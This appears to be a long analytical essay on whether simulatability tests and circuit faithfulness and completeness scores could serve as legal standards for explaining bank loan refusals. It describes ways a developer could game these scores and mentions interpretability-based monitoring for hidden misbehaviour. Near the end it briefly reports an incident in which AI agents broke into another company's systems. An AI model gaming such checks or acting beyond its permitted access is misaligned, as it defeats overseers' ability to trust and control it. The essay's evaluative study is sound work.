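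The purpose of the law should determine who takes part in the test and what they are asked. If applicants have a right to reasons so that they can contest a refusal or improve their chances, the test needs people like them and counterfactual questions about changes they could make. An engineer's success would be irrelevant. Even with the right group, an average can hide failures. When Baer and colleagues gave participants perfect explanations, one cluster predicted very well and another scored close to chance, so the average of 69% described few of them. A rule could require a minimum share of participants to reach a set accuracy, which would at least count the people who fell short.

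### How many people a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to detect a rise from 60% to 70% correct, using separate groups with and without explanations. She accepts the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent predictions per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

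Predictions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m predictions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of predictions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The regulator then needs about 1,023 predictions per group, which requires 52 people.

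The correlation could easily be higher. Participants in the study by Baer and colleagues also made 20 test predictions each, and the spread of their scores implies a correlation of about 0.09 with 85% overlap and 0.22 with perfect explanations. If both groups had a correlation of 0.22, the test would need 92 people in each. Good explanations seem to widen the gap between people who understand them and people who don't, so a test may need more participants when the explanations work. The formula also treats applications as interchangeable. If everyone predicts the same 20, the result may not hold for other applications.

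Paying online participants is cheap. Baer and colleagues paid each person £3 for a session they expected to take 20 minutes. At that rate, paying 104 people would cost £312, excluding staff time and recruitment fees. Loan officers would be harder to find, but paying them ten times as much would still cost only £3,120.

Precision is a bigger problem, because 52 people per group are only enough to tell a 10-point gain from no gain. The measured gain would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a bank whose explanations really add 10 points could get a result anywhere from 3 to 17. A pass mark of 10 would fail that bank about half the time. The regulator could instead require evidence that the gain exceeds 5 points. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the same bank would need about 205 people per group, four times as many.

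Banks also update their models, and an update can change what an explanation lets people predict. Monthly tests with 104 people would take 1,248 participants a year, because each test should use new people who haven't learned the old model. Even if the law required only a statistically significant gain, a bank whose explanations add 10 points would fail one test in five and have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. If banks could retest without limit, useless explanations could pass by chance. A useless explanation has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain in any one test, but a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 12. The law would have to limit the number of attempts and specify which updates require a new test.

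A language model could replace the human participants and make the predictions in minutes after every update, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such models can make predictions without using the explanation.

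## Simulatability tests with language models as the predictors

With 52 people in each group, a regulator could measure the benefit of an explanation only to within about seven percentage points. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used language models as the simulators and measured it to within about one point for each of 18 models. Three of these simulators each made more than 120,000 pairs of predictions, far more than Hase and Bansal's students made. A language model also keeps no memory of earlier tests, so a regulator doesn't have to recruit new participants after each update. If anyone can download the simulator, a second laboratory can repeat the test with an identical copy.

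### Standing in for people

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced counterfactual prediction as a test of free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about the model, because a reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

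Chen and colleagues score explanations on precision, the share of follow-up questions for which the explanation implies the answer the model gives. They leave out questions the explanation doesn't settle, so an explanation could get high precision by covering very little. They therefore also score generality, which rises with the variety of questions the explanation settles. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider low. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends both scores to longer outputs by checking whether the text contains the pieces of information a reader would expect.

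People made the predictions in the 2023 study, but Chen and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.34 between GPT-3 and a person. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person did, though this is a modest standard because people often disagreed with each other. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, kappa between two people was only 0.27.

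### Up to a third of the errors corrected

The test has the same two phases as Hong and Roth's study with volunteers. The simulator predicts the model's decision on a slightly different application, first without the explanation of the original decision and then with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

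For GPT-5.2, simulators were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. The explanations raised accuracy by 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of 35%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the simulators. Dividing by the possible gain allows for simulators that already predict well, as experienced loan officers would.

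The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were real records that differed in one or two features, so the test avoided the odd inserted words used for phi-CCT. All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. This is good evidence that language models' explanations of their own answers contain information about how they will answer similar questions.

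The average hides some bad cases. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it too. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of 34% overall but −30% on the moral dilemmas, where they made predictions worse.

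### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. For the Claude models, the normalised gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. Across five model families, the gain with the replacement explanations was between 88% and 95% of the original. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

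For a legal test, the part that other models can supply is the bigger concern. The model that writes a borrowed explanation has no information about the other model except its answer. Even so, with a pass mark of 25%, all five families would have passed on borrowed explanations alone. This is probably because models handle familiar problems in similar ways, so a sensible account of why a patient may have heart disease fits most of them.

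Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, raise a similar concern about well-known tables of data, where a simulator can score well just by knowing the task. They built a harder test from a survival game in which players were trained to have particular habits, such as hoarding items or avoiding fights. Explanations from the best existing method led to correct predictions 20% of the time. Checking each claim against the player's behaviour before including it in the explanation raised this to 46%.

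A fairer legal score would measure how much more a model's own explanation improves predictions than one borrowed from another model. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, that difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. If a bank's model relied on postcodes and its explanations disclosed this, the difference should be much larger, because an outsider would be unlikely to guess the reason.

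### Two ways around the explanation

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warned that it is hard to ensure people predict from the explanation and not from what they already know. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues in September 2026, shows two ways in which language models can also predict from what they already know instead of from the explanation.

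The simulators see 20 texts and a classifier's decisions on them, with or without explanations, and then predict its decisions on 20 new texts. Suppose the classifier sorts short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and a new biography describes someone who fits crowns and treats gum disease. The simulator would predict "dentist" with a good explanation, a bad one or none, because the text is obviously about a dentist. In the experiment, one explanation method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against that class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on these three professions.

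Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier had misclassified half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. But simulators given only a task description and the class names, and none of the classifier's decisions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. For three of the four simulators, even the most useful explanations generally raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, explanations lowered the score.

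One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1". It can no longer succeed just by recognising a dentist, because the labels don't show which class is "dentist". An explanation can reveal this, however. Poché and colleagues made one that only paired each hidden label with its real name, such as "Class 0" with "surgeon", and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The simulator could then go back to classifying the biographies itself and look up the matching labels. This explanation beat all six real methods in the comparison and scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. With the class names visible, it changed the score by only 0.002.

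These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason in writing, so larger ones might behave differently. Poché and colleagues also do not conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations. Their first shortcut doesn't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, because whatever a simulator can do unaided counts in both phases and cancels out. But the shortcut makes the test less sensitive, so two banks with very different explanations could get nearly the same score.

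Poché and colleagues recommend these controls:

- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did with people.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the labels, to check that the test doesn't reward it.
- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from its training.
- Run several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test enough times for a stable estimate, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.

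The first control is hard to apply to loans, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid the need for correct answers by keeping only the follow-up questions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's. An inspector could likewise test only applications that the simulator would have decided differently from the bank. But a new simulator would then need new test questions.

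### The same evidence in different words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared feature attributions with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. For the comparison, Hong and Roth turned the attributions into sentences, either by inserting the top-ranked text into a fixed template or by having a language model rewrite it. The table shows the percentage-point rise in exactly correct predictions.

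| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-ranked sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-ranked word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

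Polishing an explanation's wording can therefore remove most of its score. The rewritten version used the same attributions as the templates, so a deletion test of those attributions would not detect the change in wording.

Written reasoning seems to do better than attributions in the table, but some of its advantage may come from leaking the model's answers. In one printed example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention that office, which nearly gives away the model's answer that there was none. Reasoning borrowed from another model also helped. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so a large part of its value came from information about the passage.

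The ranking of formats isn't stable either. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' reasoning was less helpful than the shorter explanations they gave to users, the reverse of the order in the table. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from Llama's reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points. If the pass mark had been 20 points, Llama would have passed only with GPT-5 mini.

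### Weak and strong simulators

Mayne and colleagues used five simulators and published results for each. The table shows averages over the 18 models, and the last column shows the normalised gain, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Simulator | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
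| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Normalising reduces the difference between simulators but doesn't remove it. If the law required a normalised gain of 30%, these explanations would pass with the first three simulators and fail with the last two. If it required 80% accuracy with explanations, the results would be reversed. Developers release new models every few months. As simulators improve, a minimum gain could become harder to reach and a minimum accuracy easier, even if no bank changes its explanations.

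Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) that the choice of simulator can determine whether an explanation helps or harms. They looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

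Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to give explanations like those the agent had produced. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models didn't improve the predictions. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so a wrong claim could lead them to change a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

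A regulator using a weak simulator would have judged this training an improvement, while one using a strong simulator would have judged it a decline. Rescaling the scores can't reconcile these results, because they point in opposite directions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Loan applications are closer to the structured records in the Mayne study, while a bank's customer-service chatbot would be closer to the open-ended conversations in the Karvonen study.

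### Freezing one simulator

A regulator could reply that the law should name one simulator and keep it, along with its exact prompt and settings. Two laboratories would then use the same instrument, and a bank's score would no longer change whenever a developer released a new model. The regulator would need to be able to store and run the simulator itself, because a company that sells access to a model can alter or withdraw it.

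The bank could then practise on the same simulator. Hase and Potts trained models by rewarding reasoning that let a simulator predict their answers correctly. When the simulator predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its reasoning up to ten times until the prediction was correct. The simulator's score rose by 35 points on questions with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only two on ordinary follow-up questions. A bank that could predict the inspector's changes could therefore train for them, as with phi-CCT.

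A bank could also exploit the simulator's biases. Without explanations, the three weaker simulators in the study by Mayne and colleagues wrongly predicted a change in 30% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved this error. A bank might achieve part of this reduction by adding "small changes would not affect this decision" to every letter, although nobody seems to have tested this. The added sentence would correct the simulator's bias without telling the applicant the reasons for the decision.

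A frozen simulator would also become outdated. An applicant could ask a current AI model to interpret the explanation of why she was refused, and that model would be more capable than the regulator's. Results from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an explanation that helps the older model could mislead the newer one.

The regulator would eventually have to replace the simulator and adjust the pass mark. It could run the old and new simulators on the same explanations and choose a new mark that about as many banks would pass. The five simulators used by Mayne and colleagues ranked the 18 models fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings from different combinations of these simulators differed mostly among models near the middle, where scores were close. If the pass mark fell there, some banks would go from passing to failing without changing anything.

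A panel of simulators would reduce the effect of the change. Different groups of four from the five simulators produced almost the same ranking, with an agreement of 0.95, though this is partly because any two groups share three members. The regulator could replace one member at a time, but it would have to run every test on the whole panel and recalculate the pass mark at each replacement.

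## Faithfulness and completeness scores for circuits

A bank can raise its simulatability score through wording alone, because the simulator sees only the explanation and the model's inputs and outputs. For a circuit score, the bank submits a map of the parts of the network it believes are behind a refusal, and the inspector tests this map, called a circuit, by disabling parts of the network. The result doesn't depend on wording.

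The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between two names. Later studies still use the circuit they found as a test case.

### Tracing a choice between two names

Wang and colleagues tested how well GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

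The model has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that contributed to the model's preference for "Mary", the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output, along a chosen route, with the output that head gives on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the preference shrank, the head had been carrying relevant information. They started with the heads that act directly on the model's output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input.

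The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To test this copying, the researchers calculated what the name movers would output if they attended to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

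The researchers then disabled all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. Its score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A description of the circuit that omits these backup heads could match the model's normal answers but wrongly predict what happens when the name movers are disabled.

### Three criteria

To run a circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three random names. The choice of replacement affects the score, as the choice of filler does in a deletion test. In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K disabled. F is average performance on the task, measured here by the difference between the two names' scores.

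- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. The two still perform alike after the tester disables the same parts in both.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of its other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every part makes a difference in at least one situation.

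Faithfulness has a narrower meaning for circuits than for explanations in general. It measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, and two systems can perform equally well using different mechanisms.

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. The model scored 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, and its output still made "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John". Because F is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model scores 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 1 and 5, the gap is zero even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. A circuit for a bank's model could likewise match the model on average but misrepresent its refusal of a particular applicant.

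The 87% also depends partly on components that nobody mapped. Wang and colleagues left the network's other main components, blocks of neurons called MLPs, running throughout. When they disabled every MLP except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### When either part is enough

Suppose part A of a loan model triggers a refusal whenever it detects missed payments, and part B does so whenever it detects certain postcodes. An applicant has both missed payments and one of those postcodes, and the bank submits a circuit containing only A. Performance is 1 if the system refuses her and 0 if it doesn't.

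| Parts disabled in both | Circuit {A} | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, as the first row shows. But disabling A leaves the circuit with no working components, while the full model still refuses her because of her postcode. The gap of 1 is the largest possible, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit containing both parts has a gap of 0 whatever the inspector disables. It is also minimal, though she has to choose K carefully to show this. Disabling A alone changes nothing, because B still works. But if she disables B first, disabling A turns the refusal into an approval, so A matters. This is why the minimality formula allows any K.

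A legal test based only on faithfulness could favour the less complete of two circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. It had a lower faithfulness gap than the fuller circuit (0.1 versus 0.46), but it was much easier to prove incomplete, since disabling random heads or whole groups of heads was enough.

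In an analysis of these criteria on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván point out that it is debatable whether a map should include backups. In the loan example, both parts are active, so leaving out the postcode hides something that helped to refuse the applicant. A true backup is idle until another part fails. If the postcode part becomes active only when someone disables the missed-payments part, it played no role in her refusal, and nobody disables parts of a model in normal use. The completeness formula treats both cases alike. A legislator who cares about the reasons for a past decision might exclude idle backups, while one who cares about what the model could do would want them on the map.

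### Too many subsets to check

Completeness covers every subset of the circuit, and its 26 heads form 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. For each one, the tester has to run both the circuit and the model on many sentences. At one subset per second, this would take just over two years. A regulator with hundreds of machines could finish in days, but every added part doubles the work. A circuit with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

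Wang and colleagues therefore searched for bad subsets in three ways. They disabled random sets of heads, then whole groups such as the name movers, and found only small gaps. Then they built up K one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. The heads it picked came from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what most of these sets had in common.

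A bank that had tried only the first two searches could have truthfully reported that it found no serious gap. A legal test would therefore have to specify the search or let the inspector run her own. Even then, a pass would mean only that the prescribed search found no counterexample, and a better search might later find one in the same circuit.

### Parts that cancel out

The formulas can also conflict with the ordinary meaning of "complete". In one of Niels and Iván's examples, part A does the whole task alone. The network also adds the outputs of two other parts to A's result, one always −1 and the other always +1. These cancel, but removing only one of them makes the answer wrong.

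| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | No | No | Yes |
| A, −1 and +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit in the second row is incomplete, and *removing* the +1 part makes it complete. This happens because K can be empty, which turns the completeness formula into the faithfulness formula. Any part that spoils the circuit's performance therefore makes the circuit count as incomplete. A bank that failed the test could not tell from the score whether its map had left something out or included something harmful.

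In the last row, the −1 and +1 parts contribute nothing as a pair, yet both pass the minimality test, because parts are tested one at a time and removing either one breaks the circuit. If the researcher treats the pair as a single part, removing it changes nothing, and the same circuit is no longer minimal. A bank could therefore change the verdict by redrawing the boundaries between parts. Niels and Iván suggest also testing groups of parts, which brings back the problem of too many subsets.

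A cruder trick works on any network. If the bank submits the whole model as its circuit, C and M are identical, so the faithfulness gap is zero and the completeness gap is zero for every K, although the bank has explained nothing. The counterfactual test had the same weakness, since a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input.

Minimality should prevent this, but it is a weak test because the bank needs to find only one favourable K for each part. Someone also has to decide how large a difference must be to matter. Some heads in the GPT-2 circuit contributed as little as 1% of the model's score, and Wang and colleagues counted that as a real contribution.

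Any rule based on faithfulness and completeness would therefore need a limit on circuit size. Researchers often express size as a share of the network, but the share depends on what they count. The GPT-2 circuit contains 26 of 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1%, because they count each head once for every position in the sentence, and the circuit uses most heads at only a few positions. Under a 5% limit, the circuit would fail by the first count and pass by the second. Neither count includes the MLPs.

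The right size limit also depends on how closely the circuit must match the model. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a language model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the most likely part of the output distribution. A size limit is therefore easier to meet if the score covers only the model's top answers. A tight limit would also penalise accuracy when a refusal depends on hundreds of weak influences, because an accurate map would have to be large and the bank could meet the limit only by leaving some influences out.

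### Statistical tests instead of a search

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the search over subsets with statistical tests. They also wanted a reference point, since a faithfulness gap of 0.46 means little until someone knows what gap an arbitrary circuit would have. Their three strict tests are:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random input. In the experiments, the circuit had to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
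- **Independence:** once the tester disables the circuit, the performance of the rest of the network should have no statistical relationship with the full model's performance. If a relationship remains, the circuit has missed something relevant.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the tester has added to it.

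The tests covered six known circuits. Two came from small networks that researchers had built by translating a written program into network weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models: the GPT-2 names circuit, an induction circuit that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a piece of Python documentation, and a greater-than circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

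| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-2 names | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first row is valuable evidence because the tests gave the right result on both circuits whose correct form was known, and most explanation scores have never been checked against known answers. But no circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, so a law that required all three would have rejected every such circuit in the study. The two that did best came from toy networks.

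Shi and colleagues also compared each of those circuits with random circuits of various sizes. The names and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the greater-than circuit could lose about half its connections, and the names circuit about a fifth, with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test passes a circuit unless the data show that it differs from the model, so a small test would favour the bank in court. Suppose a circuit does better than the model on only 20% of inputs, well outside the permitted range. If it does better on 2 of 10 test inputs, the p-value is about 0.18 and it passes at the usual 5% level, but if it does better on 20 of 100, it clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. A legal version would have to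 put the burden on the bank to produce enough data to show that its circuit falls inside the range.

The test also counts how often the circuit beats the model without measuring by how much. The circuit that scored 1 and 5 on two inputs, where the model scored 3 on both, beats the model on one of the two, which is the ideal result.

### How search methods lose one of two routes

Most circuits now come from automated searches, which tend to produce incomplete maps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain why in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) by sorting connections into three kinds of logic gate. Every incoming part is necessary in an AND gate, any one is enough in an OR gate, and each contributes a share in an ADDER gate.

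A typical search starts from a normal run of the model and replaces internal activations one at a time with values from a different input. In the loan example, it might replace A's activation with one from an approved application. The model still refuses because of B, so the search discards A as unimportant. With A already replaced, replacing B changes the outcome, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Either result is faithful and small, which is what the search was designed to achieve.

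Running the procedure in reverse finds both parts. The search starts from the approved application and inserts activations from the refused one. Inserting either A or B alone produces a refusal. But this version misses parts of AND gates, where no single insertion is enough. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions, and they tested the combination with three search methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. The combined circuits matched the model's output about as well as ordinary circuits of the same size, and disabling them damaged the model more. The method doesn't cover every possible relationship between parts. Chen and colleagues give the example of XOR gates, which are on only when exactly one of two incoming parts is on.

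"Damaged the model more" is also how Chen and colleagues define completeness. Following several earlier papers, they disable the circuit in the full model and measure how far the output changes. A large change means that little of the mechanism remains outside the circuit. This takes one measurement instead of 67 million, but it is a different property from the one that Wang and colleagues defined, and the two can disagree:

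| Network | Circuit submitted | Faithful? | Complete by matching under removal? | Complete by damage when removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | {A} | Yes | No | No |
| A or B is enough | {A, B} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both A and B are needed | {A} | No | No | Yes |
| Any | Whole network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, removing A stops the model from refusing, so {A} counts as complete by the damage measure even though it can't produce a refusal on its own. A law that used this measure would have to require faithfulness separately. It would still need a limit on circuit size, since otherwise the whole network would pass.

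Shi and colleagues also got an odd result from the damage measure. When they replaced activations with values from similar sentences, disabling the *entire* model affected the greater-than and names tasks less than disabling the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Two other scores called completeness

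For integrated gradients, one of the methods in the deletion experiments, "completeness" means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a blank one. This property is unrelated to the completeness of circuits. If the model refuses an applicant with confidence 0.82 and a blank application with confidence 0.10, the attributions total 0.72.

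The method guarantees this total apart from rounding, so it can't serve as a test. Dividing 0.72 equally among all the features would also satisfy the rule. If a statute required "complete" explanations without defining the word, a bank could cite this property and claim to comply.

Another use of the word comes from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, built from "features" that tend to correspond to concepts people recognise. An attribution graph shows how these features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. For example, on the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum.

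The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were too easy for it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms to each graph to make up the difference. The output then matches the original exactly, so a faithfulness score that compared outputs on that prompt would be perfect by construction. The researchers warn that the match does not guarantee the same mechanism, and they check the graphs by altering features in the original model and observing what changes.

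The error terms appear in the graph as unexplained nodes, and two scores measure how much depends on them. The graph completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words in the prompt, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The graph replacement score is the share of paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each of three successive steps, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

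Neither score involves disabling the same parts in a circuit and a model, so a graph completeness of 0.80 can't be compared with any of the figures for GPT-2. Both scores also leave out why the model attended to particular earlier words, which the graphs take as given. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had very little influence in its graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly by directing attention. If a postcode affected a refusal in this way, it could be nearly absent from a graph with a high score.

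The full graphs are too big to read, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### How much of a frontier model the maps cover

Each of these maps covers only a small part of what a model does. The GPT-2 circuit describes one grammatical task in sentences built from 15 templates, in a model far smaller than today's. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the second name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They got the idea for this change from the circuit, but they could not fully explain the result because they had worked out the circuit on sentences without the extra repetition. An attribution graph covers even less than the GPT-2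 circuit, since it describes a single output on a single prompt.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of a frontier model's behaviour circuit maps explain, and two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain all of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. It said that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long reasoning and agents acting in complex environments.

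Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal and finding the causes of specific incidents. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more tractable, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

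Investigators have had to work without circuits even in serious cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside evaluators then spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page report by METR, one of the evaluators, and found no instance of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

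Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could map circuits in the network itself instead of in an imperfect substitute. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished designs, though some of them probably would. In an early application, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. Even when researchers know what each neuron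 responds to, they still have to show how the neurons combine to produce a decision before they have a circuit.

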